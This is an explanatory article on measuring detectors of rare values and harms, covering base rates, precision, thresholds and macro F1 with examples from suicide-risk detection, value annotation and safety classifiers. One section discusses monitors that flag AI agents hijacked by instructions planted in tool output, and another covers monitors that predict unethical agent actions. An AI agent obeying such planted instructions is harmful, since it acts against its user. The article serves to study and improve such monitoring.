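# Measuring whether models detect rarely expressed but important values and harms

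## What are rare values and harms, and how is their detection scored?

Detecting rare values and harms means finding the few texts in a large collection that contain something important, such as a sign that the writer is thinking of suicide, an appeal to humility in a party manifesto, or a chatbot reply that undermines a user's judgement. A detector is a system that reads each item (a sentence, a message or a whole conversation) and flags those it judges to contain the value or harm. It may be a classifier, which learns from labelled examples, or a judge, which is a large language model prompted with what to label. The base rate, written π, is the true share of items that contain the value or harm. The base rates considered here range from a few per cent down to about one item in ten thousand.

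### Rare harms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. For psychosis and mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Interpreting these base rates requires knowing their units and definitions. The first suicide figure counts people and covers only explicit signs, while the second counts messages and includes implicit signs, so the two are not interchangeable.

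OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. It expected its estimates to change as its definitions and methods matured. A footnote compares the task to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detection system therefore has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

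Harms that come from the model's side are about as rare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Its estimates imply that about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) has severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, or about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Software development and other technical subjects make up a large part of the traffic and carry very little of this risk, so a random sample consists largely of conversations with almost nothing to detect.

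These harms still matter because they affect many people and can be severe. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million and 0.07% is slightly under 600,000. At a billion users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million. A missed case of suicidal intent can end in a death, and correctly leaving harmless requests unflagged, however many there are, does not make up for that.

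### Rare values

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security or pleasure, that guides a person's choices across many situations. Shalom Schwartz set out ten basic values in 1992. In 2012, *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues) divided them more finely, and the version now in use has 19, including societal security, achievement, hedonism, tradition and humility. The values are arranged in a circle, where neighbours such as hedonism and stimulation share a motivation and values on opposite sides, such as universalism and achievement, tend to conflict. Annotators follow the guidelines in *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024) to label the values each sentence expresses, regardless of what its author believes. For example, "The attacks have taken a threatening turn for society"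 expresses societal security, even though it describes a threat to it, and "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have" expresses humility.

*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 74,231 sentences from news articles and manifestos in nine languages, which experts on values labelled under those guidelines. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that societal security appears in 7.90% of the 14,569 test sentences and humility in 0.21%, or about 31 sentences. If a detector finds three more or three fewer of those 31, the share it finds changes by about ten percentage points. Humility is probably even rarer in ordinary news. *ValuesML* explains that the project's language teams picked articles that looked likely to express values, because a random sample would have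 wasted the experts' time on market reports and sports results.

A detector that overlooks a sentence about contentment harms no one, but an analyst who relies on it may mistake similar misses for evidence that politicians hardly ever appeal to humility.

Platforms use these detectors to moderate content and to decide which conversations need special handling. AI developers use them to watch what their models do after release. Yeste and Rosso say value detectors can be used to monitor political messaging, study how online communities frame public issues, and audit language models to learn which values their output emphasizes or suppresses. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published the annotation guidelines, wants automated value detection for its own analysis of news and other text.

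### Four outcomes and the numbers built on them

Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages show suicidal intent, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector flags 48 messages, 8 of them correctly. (The numbers are invented, but the base rate is of the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's.) Each message falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
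|---|---|---|---|
| Message shows suicidal intent | 8 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) | 10 |
| Message does not | 40 false positives (FP) | 9,950 true negatives (TN) | 9,990 |
| Total | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

The usual metrics are ratios of these cells:

- Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 8/10 = 80%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 40/9,990 = 0.4%. Medical papers usually give one minus this number, the specificity.
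- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases: TP / (TP + FP) = 8/48 = 17%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 16/58 = 0.28.
- The flag rate is the share of all items that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly: 48/10,000 = 0.48%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector gets right: (TP + TN) / 10,000 = 99.58%.

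F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so an F1 of 0.28 is much nearer to the precision of 17% than to the recall of 80%. True negatives don't count toward F1, but they make up nearly all of accuracy.

Accuracy is a misleading score when harms are rare. A detector that never flags anything gets all 9,990 harmless messages right and all 10 harmful ones wrong, for an accuracy of 99.90%. A detector that finds eight of the 10 harmful messages but also flags 40 harmless ones has a lower accuracy, 99.58%. Compared with flagging nothing, a detector gains one correct answer for each true positive and loses one for each false positive, so its accuracy differs by (TP − FP) / N, where N is the number of items. Here that is (8 − 40) / 10,000, or −0.32 percentage points. A detector is therefore more accurate than one that flags nothing only if more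 than half of its flags are correct, and many useful detectors of rare harms fall short of that. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.1 points higher than one that flags nothing. F1 does separate working detectors from one that flags nothing, because the latter has no true positives and so has an F1 of zero.

Calculating any of these numbers requires assuming that every item's label is correct. That is a strong assumption, given that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

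### The threshold

Most classifiers do not answer yes or no. They give each item a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and one model can yield very different confusion matrices depending on the choice. Suppose the detector above was running at a middling threshold. The figures for a higher and a lower one, again invented, might look like this:

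| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So high that nothing passes | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 99.90% |
| High | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 99.90% |
| Middle | 8 | 40 | 80% | 17% | 0.28 | 99.58% |
| Low | 9 | 150 | 90% | 6% | 0.11 | 98.49% |

F1 is best at the high threshold, where the detector misses half of the messages that show suicidal intent. Someone running a crisis service would be unlikely to choose that threshold, because F1 weights missed cases and false alarms equally, and in this setting a missed case is worse.

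The usual threshold for assigning a label is 0.5, but Yeste and Rosso (2026) point out in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* that it flags infrequent labels too rarely. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, a score above 0.5 means that the sentence more likely than not expresses the value, and few sentences offer that much evidence for a value as rare and indirectly expressed as humility. One alternative, which Yeste and Rosso use in their work on higher-order values, is to choose the threshold for each label that gives the highest recall while keeping precision at 40% or more. In the table above, only the high threshold would qualify.

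### Three jobs for a detector

Which of these numbers matters depends on what the detector is for.

Some systems **act on single items**. OpenAI re-routes sensitive conversations to safer models, and other systems hide a post, call in a human reviewer or alert a parent. Each error affects a particular person, so the relevant measures are recall and the number of false alarms at the threshold in use. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report of failures in which a warning that should have reached a family did not. With a million messages a day and the invented rates above, moving from the middle threshold to the low one would catch 100 more true cases a day but raise 11,000 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the only consequence is that a more careful model answers the next message, but it is much harder to defend if every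 flag means a call to somebody's parents.

**Estimating how common something is.** OpenAI's percentages and those in *Who's in Charge?* are estimates of this kind. They aren't used to make decisions about individual cases, so false flags and missed cases can cancel out. At the high threshold in the table, the detector flags 10 messages and the true number is also 10, so the estimate is exactly right even though half of the flags are wrong and half of the true cases are missed. The middle threshold is better for finding people at risk, but its flag rate is nearly five times the base rate. Even at the high threshold, the errors may not cancel out if the number of true cases changes. If that number doubled to 20, the detector would flag about 15 messages, and an analyst counting flags would report a 50% increase when the true increase was 100%.

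This is also why readers should take OpenAI's warning about small differences literally. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag 0.01% of messages in traffic that contained no psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's estimate for those conditions. OpenAI published no recall or false positive rate for its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how much false alarms raise them or missed cases lower them.

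A test set used only to compare two systems can contain a much larger share of difficult cases than real traffic does. OpenAI compares versions of its chatbot this way, using language models to judge the replies. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies in the mental-health test that did not break the company's rules rose from 27% for the August 2025 model to 93% for the October one. OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The increase is evidence of improvement on hard cases, but the 27% does not show that the older model failed nearly three quarters of distressed users.

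Detectors may even rank differently on an enriched test set, where true cases are far more common than in real use. If the high and middle thresholds are treated as two rival detectors and tested on 1,000 true cases and 1,000 harmless messages, with recall and false positive rates unchanged, the middle one has an F1 of 0.89 and the high one 0.67. On the original 10,000 messages, the high one scored better, with an F1 of 0.50 compared with 0.28 for the middle one.

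## Why can an accurate detector raise mostly false alarms?

An accurate detector of a rare harm can raise more false alarms than correct ones, just as a test for a rare disease can. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the exact proportion of alarms that are false.

### Precision at a given base rate

There are two routes to a flag. Either the item is a true case and the detector catches it, which has probability π × recall, or the item is harmless and the detector flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − π) × false positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that arrive by the first route:

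precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false positive rate)

If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%, a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of 8.7%, even though it classifies 99% of all conversations correctly.

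The same formula is easier to reason with when written as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × recall / false positive rate

The last ratio is a property of the detector. Here it is 95, so a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 95. In a test set that is half harmful, the odds start even and rise to 95 to 1, which makes the detector look excellent. In real traffic, they start at 1 to 999 and rise only to about 1 to 10.5.

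| Base rate | True flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

From the 10% row downwards, the number of true flags falls tenfold at each step while the number of false flags hardly changes.

Someone who wants better precision at a base rate of 0.1% might try to raise recall. Even perfect recall would only lift precision from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 48.7%. If that cut came at the price of missing half of the true cases, precision would still be 33%, nearly four times where it started. A recall of 95% has almost no room left to grow, whereas a false positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. For most flags to be correct, the false positive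 rate has to be lower than roughly π × recall, which in this example means fewer than one false alarm per thousand harmless conversations. (None of this makes recall unimportant. Missing half of the true cases means missing 500 conversations, and precision barely registers them.)

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through a similar case for fraudsters who use AI-generated video or voices to impersonate someone on a call. When one call in a thousand is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through has a precision of 8.3%. Letting 99.9% of legitimate calls through raises the precision to 47.4%. They also suggest checking only high-value decisions, which raises the share of attacks among the calls checked.

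Even a precision of 8.7% can be useful. It is 87 times the base rate, so a reviewer will find harm far faster by reading flagged conversations than by reading at random. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) recommend the same use for a monitor of failed agent runs whose precision stays low when failures are rare. They recommend using the monitor to rank runs for review and relying on the review to determine whether a run failed.

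### Two tests on AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, payment services and web browsers. An attacker can hijack the agent by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that scan the records of finished sessions and flag suspicious ones for an analyst.

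Their main test pool came from AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions. It held 831 attacked sessions, 600 ordinary ones and 225 hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacked ones. For the detectors they trained, they fixed each threshold at a score that 80% of the training attacks reached. They then measured recall and the false positive rate on the test pool and used the formula above to calculate precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%.

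They also ran AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. They tried it with two models and left its decision rule unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
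| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |

AUROC is the probability that a random attacked session scores higher than a random harmless one, and it does not depend on the base rate. The logistic regression's 0.879 would pass for a good result in many papers. On the test pool as it stands, where half of the sessions are attacks, about 80% of its flags are correct. At a 2% attack rate it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% its precision falls to 0.4%. AUROC averages over all pairs of sessions, but the analyst's workload depends on the harmless sessions with the highest scores. (AUROC and measures built on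 precision do not always agree on which of these detectors is better, either.)

The word-frequency classifier in the last row of the table doesn't solve the problem. Each category of session in AgentDrift follows its own template, and the classifier learned those templates. When Abbasi and colleagues tried it on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, it ranked sessions about as well as chance. It raised no false alarms on AgentDrift, but the pool had only 825 harmless sessions, so its true false positive rate could still be about 0.4%. Precision might therefore be as low as 77% at a 2% attack rate, and about 15% at a 0.1% attack rate.

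*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same correction to a harder task. Half of its 1,000 short sequences of actions are ethical and half are unethical, and a monitor must predict how each sequence will end after seeing only the steps before the first openly unethical one. On this balanced set, Google's Gemma3-27B looks slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with an average F1 of 0.839 against 0.815. At a base rate of 8%, Gemma's precision is only 35%, while GPT-5.4's is 100%, though GPT-5.4 misses 31% of the unethical sequences and Gemma misses 14%. *PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of unethical sequences and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in that comparison meets this standard, which *PreAct-Bench* describes as lenient.

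The 8% is the approximate share of malicious requests in logs of real chatbot use. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that users' malice is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. If misbehaviour is much rarer, precision would be much lower. Gemma's figures imply a false positive rate of about 14%, so at a base rate of 0.1%, only 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

### From a test set to real use

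The precision figures in both of those studies are calculated rather than measured. Checking them would require running a detector on a stream where true cases are rare and then finding out which flags were right. This seldom happens, since people usually run a detector because nobody has labelled the stream.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case outside language where the answers were on public record. Their detector scans the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves and treats each one as a sign of an economic announcement. Official calendars show whether there really was one. They ran the detector on three sets of candidate dates:

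| Candidate dates | Number | Base rate | Flagged | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of the month (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

An analyst who validated the detector on the first two sets and averaged the results would expect a precision of 95.5% on the third. The measured precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts. The detector's false positive rate had been about 36% all along. The Federal Reserve dates could not reveal this because every date had a real announcement, so no flag could be false. The first Fridays included only about 36 dates without an announcement. Huang and colleagues conclude that validation at a high base rate provides almost no evidence about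 performance at a low one.

Two studies tested Polish safety classifiers, which are closer to the detectors in question here. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran their own classifier and several rivals on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of language models. Human annotators then checked the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) later ran three of the same systems on public benchmarks, including PolyGuard-PL, a largely machine-translated set in which 43.7% of the prompts are harmful. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

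| Classifier | Flags on 3,000 real prompts | Correct flags | Precision on real prompts | F1 on PolyGuard-PL | False positive rate on PolyGuard-PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 77.7% | 0.475 | 19.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.6% | 0.816 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.4% | 0.766 | 8.5% |

On real prompts, the three systems made almost the same number of correct flags but raised 19, 141 and 515 false alarms. On PolyGuard-PL, Bielik Guard comes last by a wide margin. HerBERT-PL-Guard also has a higher F1 than Bielik Guard on the other three benchmarks that Górski and colleagues used, although the lead is tiny on two of them.

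The PolyGuard-PL figures imply a precision of roughly 89% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 61% for Bielik Guard, but on real prompts Bielik Guard is the more precise of the two. Górski and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the base rate, because a detector that flags a lot does well where harm is common and badly where it is rare. The base rate accounts for part of the difference, but in the odds form of the formula, lowering it shrinks every detector's odds by the same factor. That cannot reverse the order of precision by itself, so something else must have changed as well.

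There are several possible explanations. PolyGuard-PL's labels follow a scheme close to the one HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained on, while Bielik Guard was trained partly on real Polish prompts. Górski and colleagues refitted Bielik Guard's thresholds on another dataset, whereas Wróbel and colleagues used its defaults. The annotators of the real prompts also judged each system by that system's own definition of unsafe content, so the 66 prompts that Bielik Guard flagged correctly may not be the same 66 that Qwen3Guard did. On real traffic, Bielik Guard clearly raises the fewest false alarms, but its recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches, is unknown because nobody labelled the prompts that every system passed.

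### When recall and the false positive rate do not stay fixed

The formula is correct if it uses the detector's recall and false positive rate on the traffic in question. Assuming that rates measured on a test set will be the same elsewhere is risky. The assumption is sound if real use contains the same kinds of harmful and harmless items in different proportions, but in practice the items usually change along with the base rate.

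The harmless items cause more trouble than the harmful ones. At its fixed threshold, Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. With the attack rate held at 2%, changing the mix of harmless sessions can therefore change precision by a factor of three. Precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary, 7.6% if 27% are hard negatives, as in the test pool, and 3.9% if all of them are hard negatives.

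The effect can be larger for a better detector. Suppose a detector of suicidal intent catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags only 0.01% of ordinary messages, but 20% of hard negatives such as song lyrics or a nurse's question about a patient (these numbers are invented). At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 89% if there were no hard negatives, 28% if they made up 1% of harmless messages, and 12% if they made up 3%. News of a celebrity's suicide might raise the share of hard negatives this much within a day, with no change in the number of people at risk.

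Benchmarks differ at least as much. Górski and colleagues ran their own classifier with the same thresholds on two kinds of text and found a false positive rate of 5.5% on safe text and 85.5% on the "neutral" posts of BAN-PL, a collection from a Polish social media site. Moderators had left these posts up, but many are full of profanity and insults, which the classifier is designed to detect. Each rate is a fair measurement for the text it came from, but using the wrong one in the formula would make the false positive rate wrong by a factor of about fifteen.

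Ho and colleagues warn that a test built from deliberately difficult legitimate calls may overstate how often a defence would disturb ordinary calls. Using bland text instead would understate that frequency.

Recall also varies. In the study of market announcements, the detector caught 90% of the Federal Reserve's announcements but only about 66% of the inflation reports. The close prediction of 17.7% relies on the 66% figure, which Huang and colleagues could measure only because they had the official calendar. With the recall from the Federal Reserve dates, the formula would have predicted 22.6%. That error is noticeable, but small compared with the error of expecting 95.5%. Medical researchers call the same problem the spectrum effect. A test's sensitivity depends on how ill the patients in the study were.

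Both the detection rate and the false positive rate can change in a new setting. When Abbasi and colleagues trained their logistic regression on four kinds of work and tested it on a fifth, with tools that weren't in the training data, its false positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. The rate can also vary for a detector that wasn't trained on the benchmarks. AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either benchmark, flagged 31.3% of the harmless sessions in AgentDrift and 3.8% of those in AgentDojo when run with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At the same 2% attack rate, those false positive rates would give precisions of 5.4% and 32%, respectively.

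Errors in the false positive rate usually distort estimated precision more than errors in recall. When precision is low, it is roughly π × recall / false positive rate, so a false positive rate that is ten times too low makes the estimated precision almost ten times too high. For a detector that works at all, recall rarely varies tenfold between test sets. The false positive rate is therefore the rate to remeasure on the traffic where the detector will run.

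### Reading the false positive rate from ordinary traffic

Measuring it there is easier than it sounds, because a rare harm contributes very few flags. The flag rate is the sum of the two routes from the start of this section:

flag rate = π · recall + (1 − π) · false positive rate

Subtracting the false positive rate from the share of conversations flagged leaves π × (recall − false positive rate), which can never exceed π. In the example of a million conversations, the detector flags 1.094% of them and its false positive rate is 1%, so an operator can closely estimate the false positive rate by counting flags, without labelling anything. Wróbel and colleagues make a related approximation by dividing each system's false alarms by all 3,000 prompts, because they don't know exactly how many of the prompts were harmless. At a base rate of a few per cent, the difference is negligible.

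The same reasoning underlies Anthropic's published figures for the classifiers that screen Claude conversations for dangerous weapons information. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and that its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on production traffic, which would include any harmful requests. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all of the traffic is harmless. The 0.38% figure is also less certain. It is the difference between refusal rates with and without the classifiers, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the increase on production traffic as not statistically significant.

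The 0.05% refusal rate is a sound upper limit on the false positive rate, but it becomes a less accurate estimate of that rate as the detector improves. If 0.03% of the traffic were harmful and the classifiers caught 90% of it, more than half of the refusals would be correct, and the false positive rate would be about 0.023%.

An operator can't work out a detector's precision from its flag rate alone. A detector that flags 0.05% of queries will refuse 500 in a million. If its recall is 90%, then 90 of those refusals would be correct if one query in 10,000 were harmful, but only nine if it were one in 100,000. The operator would see 500 refusals in both cases, and would have to read a sample of them to tell the two apart.

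## What does macro F1 reward, and what does it hide?

A detector of human values checks for 19 labels at once, and a safety classifier may check for a dozen or more kinds of harm. Each label has its own F1 score. To rank detectors, researchers usually average these scores into one number. When some labels are rare, they tend to choose macro F1, which weights every label equally.

### Three ways to average

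Suppose two detectors read the same 10,000 sentences for three values. Societal security appears in 1,000 of them, tradition in 200 and humility in 20. (The figures are invented, with equal precision and recall on the two commoner values.)

| Value (true cases) | A: hits / false alarms / misses | A: F1 | B: hits / false alarms / misses | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (1,000) | 800 / 200 / 200 | 0.80 | 750 / 250 / 250 | 0.75 |
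| Tradition (200) | 120 / 80 / 80 | 0.60 | 120 / 80 / 80 | 0.60 |
| Humility (20) | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 | 10 / 30 / 10 | 0.33 |
| All three | 920 / 280 / 300 | | 880 / 360 / 340 | |

When precision and recall are equal, F1 equals both, so an F1 of 0.80 on 1,000 true cases means 800 hits, 200 misses and 200 false alarms. B's F1 on humility is 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 30 + 10) = 0.33.

- Micro F1 pools the counts and then applies the F1 formula once. A gets 1,840 / (1,840 + 280 + 300) = 0.76, and B gets 1,760 / (1,760 + 360 + 340) = 0.72.
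- Macro F1 is the plain average of the three F1s. A gets (0.80 + 0.60 + 0) / 3 = 0.47, and B gets (0.75 + 0.60 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.56.
- Weighted F1 averages the F1s in proportion to the number of true cases. A gets (1,000 × 0.80 + 200 × 0.60 + 20 × 0) / 1,220 = 0.75, and B gets 0.72.

Micro and weighted F1 rank detector A above B, although A never finds humility. Even a perfect F1 on humility would raise A's weighted F1 by less than 0.02. Macro F1 ranks B higher by a wide margin. B's F1 on security would have to fall to 0.47 before its macro F1 dropped to A's, and B would then miss 533 of the 1,000 security sentences.

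Weighted F1 is an odd choice when the rarest label is the most serious, because it weights each label by how often it occurs. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) describes a competition that uses it to score how well models classify posts into four levels of suicide risk, from no explicit mention of suicide to an actual attempt. In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), which uses the same four levels, attempts make up 8.5% of posts and suicidal thoughts without a plan make up 45.3%. With those shares, attempts would get less than a fifth of the weight of suicidal thoughts without a plan.

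Macro F1 is good at exposing a detector that relies on common labels. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a model that gave news stories the common label for company earnings whatever they were about. Its micro F1 was 41.6 out of 100, but its macro F1 was only 10.9. Testing each label separately raised macro F1 to 38.2 and left micro F1 almost unchanged, so someone looking only at micro F1 would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

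### Two formulas with one name

"Macro F1" can mean two different calculations, which Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call averaged F1 and F1 of averages. Averaged F1 is the calculation above. F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the mean precision over all labels and the mean recall over all labels. Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages is always at least as high as averaged F1, and that the gap can approach 0.5.

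The choice can reverse a ranking. Let detector C be identical to A except that it flags a single sentence for humility, correctly.

| Detector | Correct humility flags | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| B | 10 of 40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| C | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

C's one humility flag is correct, so its precision on humility is 100%, which lifts its mean precision from 47% to 80%. F1 of averages therefore ranks C first, although C misses 19 of the 20 humility sentences. Averaged F1 combines precision and recall for each label before averaging, so C's 5% recall on humility keeps its score for that label low despite the perfect precision. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 for this reason.

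This happened to Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), whose *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* describes their entry in a competition to detect 20 human values in arguments. They tuned their models on averaged F1, unaware that the organisers used F1 of averages. On a test set of 279 arguments from Islamic religious texts, their best model scored 0.254 on averaged F1, 18% above the organisers' baseline, but none of their four models beat the baseline by the official formula.

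Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, still use the competition's formula, F1 of averages. They apply it to an earlier dataset of values in arguments and skip any value with no true cases in the part of the test set being scored. Others count such labels as zero. In *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (2026), only 53 of 135 categories occur in the test set, so even a perfect system could not score above 53/135, or 0.39.

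Safety papers also use a version that averages the F1 for "unsafe" with the F1 for "safe". When harm is rare, a detector can score almost perfectly on the safe class without finding any harm. If 10 of 10,000 messages show suicidal intent, a detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 on the unsafe class and 0.9995 on the safe one, for a macro F1 of 0.50. Where harm is common, always answering "unsafe" has a similar effect, and *PL-Guard* (2025) notes that this scores 0.438 on its Polish test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses "macro-F1" for an average over separate benchmarks, which is unrelated to rare labels.

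Readers often cannot tell which version of macro F1 a paper uses. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) reviewed 42 overview papers of recent classification competitions. Macro F1 was the most frequent metric, but fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula for the metric they used.

### Equal weights, unequal base rates

Even averaged F1 does not treat labels equally in every sense. Each label's F1 includes precision, and precision depends on the base rate. In terms of the detector's own rates,

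F1 = 2π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false positive rate + π)

The same detector, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, has an F1 of 0.85 when a label's base rate is 10%, 0.57 when it is 1% and 0.14 when it is 0.1%. Opitz concludes that macro F1 lacks what he calls prevalence invariance, so a macro F1 of 0.50 on newspaper text and one of 0.40 on manifestos cannot be compared unless the labels are about equally common in both.

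He also describes a remedy, rescaling the table of outcomes as if every class were equally common. This removes the effect of the base rate from comparisons between datasets. But for a rare harm, the rescaled score describes a hypothetical stream in which half of the messages are harmful and there are almost no false alarms. After rescaling, the detector above would score 0.88.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, argue that macro F1 gives rare labels more than equal influence. They take two labels with base rates of 50% and 10%. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, an average of 0.42. Perfecting the rare label would then raise the average to 0.83, while perfecting the common one would raise it only to 0.59, because the rare label's F1 starts much closer to zero.

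### F1 sets its own threshold

Teams often tune thresholds to maximize macro F1, which affects rare labels. F1 equals twice the number of hits divided by the number of flags plus the number of true cases. Suppose a detector gives a sentence a well-calibrated probability *s* of expressing humility. Flagging that sentence adds 2*s* to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the ratio only if 2*s* exceeds the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best F1 the detector can achieve, as Lipton and colleagues proved.

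If the best achievable F1 is 0.80 for security and 0.33 for humility, the thresholds should be 0.40 and about 0.17. Both are below the usual 0.5, and no single threshold suits both values. Yeste and Rosso still use one tuned threshold for all 19 values in their main results, to avoid tuning 19 separate ones. Lower thresholds help rare labels up to a point, because a detector that gives those labels low scores can still flag some cases.

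The rule goes wrong when the detector is uninformative and gives every sentence the same score, the base rate. Flagging every sentence then maximizes F1. In Yeste and Rosso's test data, where humility has a base rate of 0.21%, flagging all 14,569 sentences would give an F1 of 0.0042. Flagging none would give 0, and Chen and colleagues show that random guessing at the base rate gives an F1 equal to the base rate, here 0.0021.

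Lipton and colleagues saw this behaviour when assigning 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. They had compressed the text data to speed up training, which can erase the rare words that identify rare topics. With thresholds tuned for macro F1, the system attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of all test documents. The best F1 for "Platypus" was under 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002. Thresholds tuned for micro F1 did not cause this problem, because micro F1 pools counts across labels, which makes it best not to assign a rare label when the detector's scores carry no information about it.

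If a system over-applied "Suicidal intent" instead of "Platypus", it would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms, yet its macro F1 would be slightly higher as a result. The opposite error, flagging too little, is also likely in practice. Lipton and colleagues show that when a team picks the threshold from a limited sample, an uninformative detector may happen to give its highest score to a true case, which makes a threshold that flags almost nothing appear best. This risk persists until the sample reaches roughly 1/π² items, or about 226,000 sentences for humility.

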